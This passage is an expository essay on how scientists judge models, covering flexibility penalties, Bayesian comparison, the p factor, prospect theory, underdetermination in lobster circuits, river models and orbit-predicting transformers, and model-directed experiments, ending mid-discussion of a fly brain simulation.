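Bayesian statisticians penalise flexibility by averaging the probability of the data over all the values a model's parameters might have had before it was fitted. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* that the penalty comes from considering every explanation a model allows, not just the best one.

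We can apply a simple example from Navarro's *Between the devil and the deep blue sea* to a drug. One model is a general law that the drug always works. The other gives the drug an unknown probability of working and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the first ten patients all recover. The law gave this result a probability of 1. The other model spread its probability evenly over eleven possible recovery counts, from zero to ten, so it gave this result a probability of only 1/11. The data favour the law by 11 to 1, even though the other model fits them perfectly when the drug's probability of working is set to 1.

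The penalty depends on the range of values the modeller considered possible. If the flexible model had allowed only probabilities from 0.9 to 1, it would have given ten recoveries a probability of 0.62, and the law's advantage would have shrunk to 1.6 to 1. This can be a strength, because a modeller who already knows roughly what a parameter should be incurs a smaller penalty for including it. But two people with the same equations can get different answers if they choose different ranges.

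Navarro then adds a single failure. The law gave any result that includes a failure a probability of zero, so the Bayesian comparison rules it out in favor of the flexible model, however many thousands of patients recover afterwards. Yet the flexible model started by treating "always works" and "never works" as equally likely. A sensible doctor would keep the law and allow for an occasional error. Navarro calls the example silly and doesn't think it discredits the Bayesian method, since statisticians can invent a problem that makes any method look bad. Without the failure, for example, Bayesian support for the law approaches certainty as recoveries accumulate, while support under one form of cross-validation never does.

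### Measuring flexibility directly

Narrowing the range from 0–1 to 0.9–1 made the drug model less flexible without removing a parameter. A model's flexibility also depends on how it combines its parameters. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues studied this in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* using bifactor models, which psychologists use to explain why people's answers to different questions are correlated. A bifactor model has a general factor that affects every answer and several specific factors that each affect one group of answers.

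They generated 10,000 random tables of correlations among 16 variables and fitted three bifactor models, each with 48 free parameters, to every table. The model with three specific factors fitted 41.7 per cent of the tables to a set standard, compared with 35.0 per cent for the model with four and 29.6 per cent for the model with five. Dividing the variables into three groups puts 35 of the 120 possible pairs within a group, while dividing them into five puts only 18 there, so the model with fewer specific factors can account for more of the correlations that the general factor doesn't explain.

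The result matters for the "p factor", a supposed general tendency towards mental disorder. Hundreds of studies of it have appeared in about a decade, and most rely on the good fit of a bifactor model. Bonifay and colleagues argue that psychologists mistook repeated good fits for successful replication, even though the estimated links between factors and symptoms varied markedly between studies. In 2022, Martina Bader and Morten Moshagen had concluded from three million simulated tables that the number of parameters explained most of the differences in flexibility between such models. Bonifay and colleagues reply that the models compared had different numbers of parameters, so the comparisons couldn't isolate the effect of form. A drawback of their own tables is that they deliberately included every mathematically possible pattern, and many of those would never turn up in a survey of symptoms.

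Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form*, deal with this problem by restricting the artificial data. They examined how much certain money people consider as good as a gamble, using 25 gambles with two prizes each. The artificial answers had to lie between the two prizes, and a better gamble had to get a higher answer. They then calculated

restrictiveness = model's average error on artificial data / baseline's average error on the same data

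where the baseline values each gamble at its average payout. A model that can match all the artificial data scores 0, and a model that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

Cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of risky choice, scored only 0.28 for restrictiveness in a version with three free parameters. On the real answers of 179 people, it achieved 95 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline. A rival theory with two parameters was more restrictive, at 0.47, but achieved only 27 per cent. Prospect theory's success is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the theory would also have fitted most other orderly answers people might have given. Some of its flexibility is still useful, since the parameter that describes how people distort probabilities improved the fit a great deal while making the theory only slightly less restrictive.

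The 95 per cent came from cross-validation, so overfitting can't explain it. But cross-validation doesn't show what the theory could not have fitted, which is what Roberts and Pashler asked. With enough data, a flexible model can predict held-out data very well even if it ruled out few possible results beforehand.

### Possible and plausible failures

Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed a more general measure in 2015, the share of all possible data patterns that a model can produce. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, found it unreliable. It can rate a special case of a model as more flexible than the full model, which is impossible because the full model can produce every pattern the special case can. They recommend established methods such as cross-validation and Bayesian comparison. But more sophisticated measures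 can have the same fault. Navarro found in 2004 that a version of the "minimum description length" criterion rated a simple formula for forgetting as more complex than a general formula that includes it.

Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that even a perfect measure of a model's flexibility would not be enough to judge a good fit. It would show whether a bad fit was possible, but a good fit is persuasive only if a bad one was plausible.

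In the memory experiment, the theory with the adjustable rate allows half the square. Suppose a rival theory predicts only that after a day people still remember more than half of what they knew, which allows three-quarters of the square. The rival is more flexible by Veksler's measure. But if psychologists expected people to lose most of the words, and the scores turn out to be 60 and 35, the rival has passed a test it could easily have failed. The theory with the adjustable rate would have fit the scores even if people had lost most of the words.

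Vanpaemel wants researchers to compare a model's prior predictive distribution with what he calls the data prior. The prior predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible outcomes before anyone fits it. The data prior describes how plausible those outcomes are before anyone takes the results into account. This comparison is the most direct answer to Roberts and Pashler's question about the likelihood of other outcomes, but it is also the hardest to automate, because someone has to judge what was plausible. A researcher who makes that judgment after seeing the results can easily exaggerate how likely they were to contradict the theory.

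### More parameters than data

Parameter counts are especially misleading for large neural networks, which often predict held-out examples well despite having far more parameters than training examples. The tank's cubic predicted terribly with only as many parameters as readings.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs after shuffling the labels at random, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "truck". The networks fitted even these labels almost perfectly. Networks of the same design trained on the correct labels also fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, but they recognised new photographs well too.

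A model with spare parameters can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Suppose a model has two inputs and adds up the weights of whichever are on, and its only training example has both inputs on and an output of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit exactly, and so do weights of 101 and −99. Ordinary training that starts with both weights at zero changes them by equal amounts, so it ends at 1 and 1. With only the first input on, the trained model predicts 1, whereas the other solution would predict 101. Both solutions have two parameters, so counting parameters can't show which one training will reach.

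As modellers add parameters, the error on new data often falls, rises until the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Alicia Curth and colleagues argue that, in several simpler kinds of model, the second fall disappears if one counts "effective" parameters, which reflect how strongly predictions depend on particular training examples. *What is overfitting* (2021) notes that harmless overfitting seems paradoxical only to someone who expects simpler models to generalise better, but warns against giving up that expectation lightly. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, review the benefits of models with more parameters than data and conclude that complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress.

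These discoveries make large networks more useful for prediction, but if a network could have matched any set of labels, matching the correct ones in training is still no evidence for it. The evidence has to come from outside the training data, as it does for Centaur, which has thousands of parameters for every choice.

### The limits of selection scores

Navarro mainly objects that all these methods address a statistical question that may not be the scientific one. They estimate how well a model will predict more data from the same source, but scientists also want a theory to lead them to new experiments, and nobody can score a model on data from experiments that haven't been thought of yet.

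Navarro's example of a successful theory is Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of how animals learn that a signal predicts food or a shock. In the model, learning depends on the difference between what arrives and what all the signals together predict. Suppose a light and a tone have each come to predict one pellet of food. Presented together, they predict two. If only one pellet arrives, the model implies that the animal's response to each signal will weaken, even though a pellet has followed each signal every time. Experimenters later found this effect, called overexpectation. Navarro considers such discoveries more impressive than the model's fit to existing experiments.

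Navarro also describes a failure from work with Michael Lee, in which they asked people how similar nine shapes were, using circles, squares and triangles in red, green and blue. Using the best statistical criterion they knew of, they selected a description with four dimensions, two for colour and two for shape. This description did very badly when they used it to model how people sort the same shapes into categories. People who are sorting can attend to whether something is a circle, and "circle or not" wasn't one of the four dimensions. A description with six yes-or-no features worked better, although they had no reason to prefer it based on the similarity ratings alone.

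In later work, Navarro and colleagues largely ignored the scores. They listed the main qualitative patterns in their data, such as one curve crossing another, and checked whether their model produced those patterns under most values of its parameters. This handles flexibility well, because a pattern that appears whatever the parameter values can't be a product of calibration and comes, in Worrall's terms, from the core of the model.

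In *What factors are most important in finding the best model of a psychological process?*, Evans (2020) replies that psychologists should judge a model against all possible data, and that quantitative methods are more principled than looking for trends by eye. Evans also worries that if modellers can dismiss some of their assumptions as incidental, they could end up with a theory that fits anything. The same worry applies if a psychologist decides which patterns matter after seeing which ones the model gets right. Neither AIC nor cross-validation penalises this kind of flexibility.

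## Whether matching the output identifies the mechanism

A model with hardly any flexibility can predict surprising results and still work differently from the system it represents. If two mechanisms produce the same output, both will fit data about that output equally well. A match therefore shows only that a mechanism could be responsible for a phenomenon.

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the ones that do. William Dray introduced the term "how-possibly" in 1957 for explanations that remove a reason for thinking something could not have happened. Schelling's checkerboard model gives a how-possibly explanation of segregated cities.

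The wider problem is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence isn't enough to determine which of several explanations is correct. Sometimes this is permanent. For example, Newton's physics predicts the same motions within the solar system whether it is at rest or drifting through space at a constant velocity, so nobody could discover the drift by measuring those motions. More often, it lasts only until someone collects a different kind of data, and the difficulty is knowing which kind to collect.

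### One at a time or all at once

In an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised a short list, then saw a single item and said whether it was on the list. Their response times rose almost linearly with the length of the list. Sternberg concluded that people search memory by comparing the new item with the memorised ones one at a time (serially) rather than all at once (in parallel). Townsend (1990) writes in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this interpretation was persuasive and that the result disconfirmed a significant class of parallel models.

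Suppose each comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average and the new item isn't on the list, so people have to check every item. Serial search would take an average of 40, 80, 120 and 160 milliseconds for lists of one to four items. If all the comparisons ran at once and at full speed, people would have to wait only for the slowest. If comparison times followed an exponential distribution, a common assumption, the average waits would be 40, 60, 73 and 83 milliseconds. These times rise by less with each added item, so Sternberg's straight line counts against this kind of parallel search.

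But another parallel model assumes that people have a fixed capacity for making comparisons and divide it equally among those still unfinished. With three items, each comparison runs at a third of full speed, so three comparisons that would take 40 milliseconds each on their own all finish after 120 milliseconds. Even if some comparisons need more work than others, the search ends when all the work is done, and the total time doesn't depend on how people divide their capacity. This model and the serial model therefore predict the same distribution of response times, so repeating the experiment with more people would never distinguish them.

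Townsend's subtitle insists that serial and parallel processing can nevertheless be told apart. One method is to make each comparison easier or harder separately. In this example, an easy comparison needs 40 milliseconds of full capacity and a hard one 60:

| | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Parallel, full speed | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Parallel, shared capacity | 80 | 100 | 120 |

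The second hard comparison adds as much time as the first in serial search, but adds no time in parallel search at full speed, because the two delays overlap. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* used this contrast, together with related measures, to study how people see separate shapes as groups, and found the serial pattern.

The method assumes that making one comparison harder doesn't slow the other. It does when the comparisons share capacity, which is why the first and last rows of the table are identical. To tell those two models apart, a psychologist would need to know when each comparison ended. With two easy comparisons, one ends after 40 milliseconds and the other after 80 in serial search, whereas both end after 80 if they share capacity. Tasks that people can answer after a single comparison sometimes reveal this difference.

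The answer may also vary from person to person. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* applied similar tests to how people process faces. Most participants' results resembled either the serial or the parallel predictions, but some fell in between. The researchers then fitted models that mix the two.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Memory search involves only a few rival models. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) counted how many versions of a small nerve circuit could produce the same behaviour. The circuit is in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls stomach muscles. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every one and a half seconds.

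Their simplified version had three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Each synapse was inhibitory, so a burst in one neuron silenced the next, which then fired once the inhibition wore off. Prinz and colleagues took five or six versions of each neuron, making 150 combinations. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths between 0 and 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), making 135,000 combinations. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

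| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 |

The features included the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Only 2.2 per cent of the circuits met the stricter requirement, but they included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range, including zero.

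Prinz and colleagues then tightened the requirement by picking one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and looking for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and the strengths of most synapses in these groups still covered the whole range. Requiring a closer match therefore eliminated many circuits but did not establish how strong most of the synapses were.

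The strength of the seventh synapse, by contrast, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits that met the stricter requirement, and physiologists had already found that this synapse is weak in real animals. Matching the rhythm did identify one part of the mechanism, then. A modeller who had found a single good circuit by hand could not have known which of its seven strengths the rhythm constrained.

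Measuring the properties of real neurons should show which circuit a lobster has. Experimenters had already made some of these measurements and found that the conductances of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Prinz and colleagues suggest that lobsters reach the same rhythm with different circuits, because the body regulates the rhythm more tightly than the circuit's components. If so, it would be a mistake to look for one correct set of strengths.

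Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned this conclusion and whether a database of simulations is suited to establishing it. Their caution seems right. The simulations show that very different circuits could produce the rhythm, but only measurements can show how much these circuits vary among lobsters. A severalfold difference in a neuron's conductances is much smaller than the hundredfold range of synapse strengths that worked in the simulations.

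Later work also found that circuits with similar output can have very different parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a set of simulated pyloric circuits chosen for their similar timing. Across that set, seven of the 15 parameters still covered more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

Intervening on a circuit might identify its mechanism better than matching its output more closely. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift the timing of their bursts and so reveal the strengths of the connections between them. Prinz and colleagues suggested a similar constraint, that each model circuit must keep working when chemicals in the nervous system alter its neurons and synapses. They did not apply it to their 452,516 circuits,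 so their study doesn't show how many would have met it.

### Many models of one river

Hydrologists face the same difficulty when they predict a river's flow from rainfall. They call it equifinality, a word borrowed from the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can leave similar landscapes. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, uses it to mean that there are many acceptable models that the available data can't easily reject.

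Suppose 100 units of rain fall on dry soil, drain to an underground store, and flow from there to the river. In one model, the soil releases half its water each day and the underground store releases a tenth. A second model swaps the two rates. Both models produce the same daily river flow from this rain, so flow data alone can't distinguish them.

| | Soil drains quickly | Soil drains slowly |
|---|---|---|
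| River flow on days 1 to 4 | 0, 5, 7, 7.55 | 0, 5, 7, 7.55 |
| Water in the soil after day 4 | 6.25 | 65.6 |
| Water underground after day 4 | 74.2 | 14.8 |

The flows stay identical on every later day, for any pattern of rain, because the order of the two delays doesn't affect when the water comes out. Even a century of perfect river measurements therefore wouldn't show which model is right, though one rough measurement of the soil would. A town could use either model for flood warnings, but a farmer who planned irrigation with the wrong one would be badly misled.

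Real hydrological models have many more parameters, and their fits are approximate. Beven reports that modellers commonly find acceptable fits far from the best-fitting parameter values, and that the best values can change when they use a different period of data. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, also emphasise that the ambiguity extends to a model's structure as well as its parameter values. Modellers who search only for the best fit miss these alternative values and structures.

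Adding realism can make the mechanism harder to identify, because representing another process requires more parameters, often without new data to determine them. Beven argues that even a mathematically perfect model would have this problem, since measurements of rain and flow contain errors. He therefore recommends keeping all the acceptable models and using the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Beven (2002), in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, had already proposed a way to test hypotheses while keeping many models, since new data can still eliminate some of them.

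Measurements of water inside the catchment, the land that drains into the river, would be the obvious new data. Hydrologists take such measurements, but they are hard to compare with a model's output. A model may calculate the average moisture of a block of soil several metres across, while an instrument measures a sample a few centimetres wide. If the two disagree, the model may be wrong, or the sample may have come from an unusually wet spot. In the example with two stores, the models' predictions are so far apart that this uncertainty would hardly matter, but in practice the models that fit the existing data may differ by much less.

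### Orbits without a law of force

Neural networks have the advantage that researchers can inspect every part of them. Serre and Pavlick's example of networks that predict orbits without recovering Newton's law comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On new sequences, its R², a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9999.

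Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity by training it further to output the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

They also trained it on the size of the force in a larger set of solar systems. To describe its answers, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is

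F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear at all. When they applied the same procedure to a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, it recovered the correct law every time.

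They conclude that the network relied on piecemeal heuristics instead of one universal law. To check whether the planets' tiny masses were the cause, they trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a nonsensical formula.

Their work on the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict so well without the right mechanism. They trained networks on sequences of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. A network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between such boards. Similarly, a network that only has to continue an orbit may not need to learn the force.

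### Two replies about the orbits

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the further training destroyed the information it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. On 50 new sets of orbits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after further training of the whole network. The data for that training gave every star the same mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance.

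Further training can also err in the other direction. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted badly, and their activity before retraining revealed almost nothing about the gas's energy. A fully retrained network still estimated the energy fairly well, because it had learned to do so during the test.

This serious objection to Vafa and colleagues' method makes their negative result much less secure, but it doesn't establish that the network uses force to predict orbits. Internò and colleagues needed the true forces to choose the weights in their sum, and a researcher may be able to read a quantity from a network's activity even if it plays no part in the predictions, a problem Vafa and colleagues had already raised. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was also only approximate. It adds a 1/r² term to a leftover expression, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r²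 by the masses. Internò and colleagues rely on correlations, and a better test would be to alter the activity that corresponds to the force and see whether the predicted orbit bends as it should.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the network itself. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates with some added noise, and varied how many past positions each network could use. The table gives the R² of the best estimates from the networks' internal activity.

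| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, a network apparently fits an ellipse and continues it, as Johannes Kepler might have done. Given two, it apparently calculates a force, as Newton would have. The second result makes sense, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

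and a network that sees only two positions can hardly get the third right without something close to the acceleration.

The networks that used more positions also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with less of Newton's mechanism. This is stronger evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to mechanism than Vafa and colleagues' result, and it doesn't depend on retraining.

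Testing the two kinds of network in an unfamiliar situation could tell them apart. If a second massive body passed close to the planet, the planet would leave its ellipse. A network that continued the old ellipse would fail, while one that calculated forces could in principle be extended to include the new body. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

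### How far extra constraints help

The usual answer to underdetermination is to add constraints until only one candidate model is left. This is good advice, but a constraint helps only if the models predict different results for it. More measurements of the same output, however precise, often fail to distinguish the models. Measuring an internal quantity, intervening on one part, or testing a new situation is more likely to reveal a difference.

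*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. Each program includes a world model, which predicts how the program's internal representation of the machine will change after an action. Some programs scored highly even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers intervened on one of them, TD-MPC2, by removing the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, then planning with the world model alone. Performance on the pendulum and the pole fell sharply when the program had learned from images. Where the world model predicted accurately, planning with it alone worked as well as the complete program. The other parts had been compensating for an inaccurate world model, and the scores alone could not have shown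 this.

Requiring one model to fit several datasets at once, as Newell wanted for theories of the mind, can also help, but only if the modeller uses the same parameter values for all of them. Beven warns that if the modeller adds a new process with its own free parameters for each new dataset, the number of acceptable models may grow.

Constraints can only select among candidates that someone has thought of. Sternberg's straight line seemed to leave only serial search because the parallel models people had in mind assumed that adding items did not slow each comparison. A how-actually explanation is therefore always somewhat provisional, but this is no reason to treat every explanation as merely possible. Someone who doubts a mechanism that has survived internal measurements and interventions should be able to describe a rival that would have survived them too.

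How much remains undetermined also depends on how detailed the explanation is. The lobster simulations don't determine most synapse strengths, but all the successful circuits produce their rhythm through inhibition and rebound. Physiologists had established the wiring by experiment, so they have good grounds for treating inhibition and rebound as a how-actually explanation of the rhythm. An explanation that also specified the strength of each synapse would be only a how-possibly one.

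Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) stress in *From Observation to Insight* that interpreting a neural network isn't the same as interpreting the world. Even a complete account of how a network predicts would be a how-actually explanation of the network and, at best, a how-possibly explanation of its subject. In the orbit experiment, which they call the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation, researchers can compare the network's workings with a law they already know, but they often can't do this for gene regulation. Posner and colleagues cite research on networks trained on single-cell data, whose internal workings reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Such networks have also not yet outperformed simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbing a cell's genes.

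## How experiments chosen with a model differ from tests of a theory

A model that leaves the mechanism open can still help researchers decide which experiment to run next. For example, nobody could switch on every neuron in a living fly's brain, one at a time, and watch what the fly does. A biologist can do this in a computer simulation and then test, in living flies, the few neurons that seem to matter. The second step is a model-directed experiment, meaning one whose conditions were chosen using a model.

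An experiment chosen with a model and a test of a theory may look the same in the laboratory. They differ in why researchers chose the conditions and in what the result can support or refute.

| | Test of a theory | Model-directed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What selects the conditions | The theory implies a definite result that people would not otherwise expect | The model's output is extreme, unexpected or different from another model's |
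| Which claim is at risk | A general claim | The model's accuracy in those conditions |
| What success supports | The general claim | The model's accuracy, and whatever the experiment found |
| What failure refutes | The theory, or an assumption behind the prediction | The model's accuracy there, and often nothing more general |

An experiment chosen with a model can also test a theory. Flies covered in dust clean themselves from front to back. Zhang, Guo and Simpson (2020), in *Spatial Comparisons of Mechanosensory Information Govern the Grooming Sequence in Drosophila*, had a computational model in which flies groom the front first because the head receives stronger sensory input. To test this, they used two beams of light to stimulate touch-sensitive bristles on different parts of the body, and found that the ratio between the two inputs determined where a fly started. They chose these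 conditions using the model, but the experiment also tested a general claim about how flies choose where to groom, which would have been in doubt if the ratio had made no difference.

### Discovery and theory testing

Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, make a similar distinction. In what they call discovery-oriented research, a theory implies that some kind of effect exists but not where to find it. Their example is the theory that bodily sensations and movements influence judgments about related abstract ideas. Psychologists have tested whether holding hot coffee makes people rate a stranger as warmer, and whether turning a roll of kitchen paper clockwise makes them more open to new experiences. Other researchers repeated the studies and found neither effect. But the theory didn't imply these two effects in particular, so a researcher could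 blame each failure on a poor choice of experiment and try another.

Researchers test a theory by checking for an effect that the theory implies must occur. For example, the equations of SIMPLE, a theory of memory, imply that a longer delay between learning and recall makes recall less accurate. If the delay makes no difference, that is evidence against the theory.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky illustrate the consequences with invented numbers. They assume that a study detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and reports a non-existent one 5 per cent of the time.

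| | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the effect exists if the theory is true | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the effect exists if the theory is false | 2% | 20% |
| Belief in the theory beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after a positive result | 66% | 80% |
| Belief after a negative result | 48% | 20% |

In discovery-oriented research, a negative result hardly matters, and a positive result is correct only about half the time. Out of 100 such studies, about six look for an effect that exists. The studies detect about five of these effects, but also report about five that don't exist. In theory-testing research, a positive result is correct 96 per cent of the time.

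Oberauer and Lewandowsky think the best way to link a theory firmly to its predictions is to write it as a computational model. Whether an experiment chosen with a model tests a theory depends on two links, one from the theory to the model and one from the model to the prediction. A neural network fitted to brain recordings gives an exact prediction for any sentence, so the second link is strong. But if hardly any theory went into the network, a wrong prediction is evidence against only the network.

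The same is true of many simulations whose parts do have names. *Building Simulations from the Ground Up* (MacLeod and Nersessian, 2013) reports a four-year study of two laboratories that simulate the chemistry of cells. The researchers there have no general theory to start from. They piece their simulations together from experimental results, published papers and standard algorithms, and try different structures until one works. A failed prediction in such a laboratory is a reason to rebuild the simulation.

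However, an accurate model can make positive results as reliable as those from theory testing, even if nobody knows why the model works. In the invented example, positive results are more reliable in the theory-testing case only because 60 per cent of the effects tested are real, compared with 6 per cent in the other case. A model that picked out conditions where 60 per cent of the effects were real would make positive results equally reliable, but researchers would still not know which general claim to believe.

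### Exploratory experiments

Scientists ran experiments without a theory to test long before computers could suggest which experiments to run. In 1997, the historian Friedrich Steinle called these exploratory experiments. One of his examples is Charles Dufay, who tried to electrify many different materials in the 1730s and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, though he had no theory that predicted two. In Steinle's account, an exploratory experimenter varies many conditions to find out which ones matter, and often has to invent the concepts needed to describe the results.

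The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall added in 2005 that such experiments still depend on background theory. A biologist who measures the activity of thousands of genes at once may have no hypothesis about any of them, but still assumes that genes are worth measuring. Franklin-Hall argued that instruments that take so many measurements at once make exploration much more efficient, because a biologist no longer needs a hypothesis to choose which few genes to measure.

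A model-directed experiment is narrower than an exploratory one, since the researcher has already used the model to choose certain conditions. It resembles exploration in that the researcher may have no general claim to defend. Peschard and van Fraassen, in *The Experimental Side of Modeling*, reject the view that experiments are simply a "tribunal" for models, because scientists shape experiments and models together.

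In one case, a model determined what researchers measured. Anthony Chemero and his colleagues wanted to test Martin Heidegger's idea that people relate to a tool differently when they are absorbed in using it. The researchers interpreted absorption to mean that the person and the tool form a single system, governed more by the interactions between its parts than by the parts themselves. Such systems produce a distinctive pattern of irregular fluctuations called pink noise, so the researchers measured the noise that experimenters usually try to remove. If they hadn't found pink noise, they could have given up either Heidegger's idea or their interpretation of it.

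### Choosing an experiment that separates rivals

Models are also useful for finding experiments on which rival explanations disagree. Statisticians measure how useful an experiment is likely to be by its expected information gain, the average amount by which its result will reduce uncertainty. If p is the probability that the first of two models is right, and one of them must be, the uncertainty in bits is

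H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If both models are equally credible, H is 1 bit. Suppose model A gives some outcome a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1. If the outcome occurs, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.1. H is then 0.47 bits either way, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Expected gain (bits) |
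|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 |

The last experiment can't distinguish between the models. The second and third show that how informative an experiment is depends on more than the size of the disagreement. The predictions differ by 50 points in both, but the second is more informative because model A would be ruled out if the outcome didn't occur.

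The calculation assumes that one of the models is right. If a third model is the correct one and also predicts 90 per cent, the first experiment will probably favour A even though A is false.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to compare neural networks as models of how people recognise images. They considered expected information gain the ideal basis for choosing images, but too hard to calculate for such networks without strong assumptions, so they used a simpler score. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they scored images by the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7.

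Suppose network A gives an image 0.95 for 7 and 0.10 for 3, while network B gives it 0.88 for 3 and 0.15 for 7. Subtracting the two low values from 1 gives 0.90 and 0.85, and the image's score is the lowest of the four resulting numbers, 0.85. A program started with random dots and adjusted them repeatedly to raise the score, and the researchers accepted images that reached about 0.75. People then judged the images. Because the networks disagreed about each image, people's answers had to count against at least one of them.

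Ordinary photographs are much worse than images chosen with a model at showing whether a network uses the same information as people. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. The traces differ because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network could classify nearly every new photograph as people do while using information that people never notice.

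In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Some of the nine networks had learned only to label images, while the generative ones had also learned what images of each digit look like. When two label-only networks disagreed about an image, it was often meaningless to people, which was evidence against both networks. A generative network predicted people's judgments best overall, but the label-only networks did better on the ordinary digits, so a test using only those digits would have ranked the networks differently.

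The second experiment used small photographs of animals and vehicles, seven networks and 60 people. The winning network had the same architecture as one of the label-only networks but had also learned to model the images themselves. This comparison comes closer to testing a general claim because the two networks had so much in common. However, they also differed in that the winner adjusted its representation of each image 20 times before classifying it.

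The results support the claim that these generative networks modeled people's judgments better than their rivals did. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also be partly generative, but the results support this theory only weakly. None of the networks reached the noise ceiling, so none works quite as people do.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

The most thorough of these studies, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), tested a model against living flies. The model simulates about 127,000 neurons of the fruit fly's brain using a map of their connections. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of connections between them. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on the chemical the firing neuron probably releases. A neuron fires when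 its voltage reaches a threshold. The model's only free parameter is the strength of one connection.

When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the wiring.

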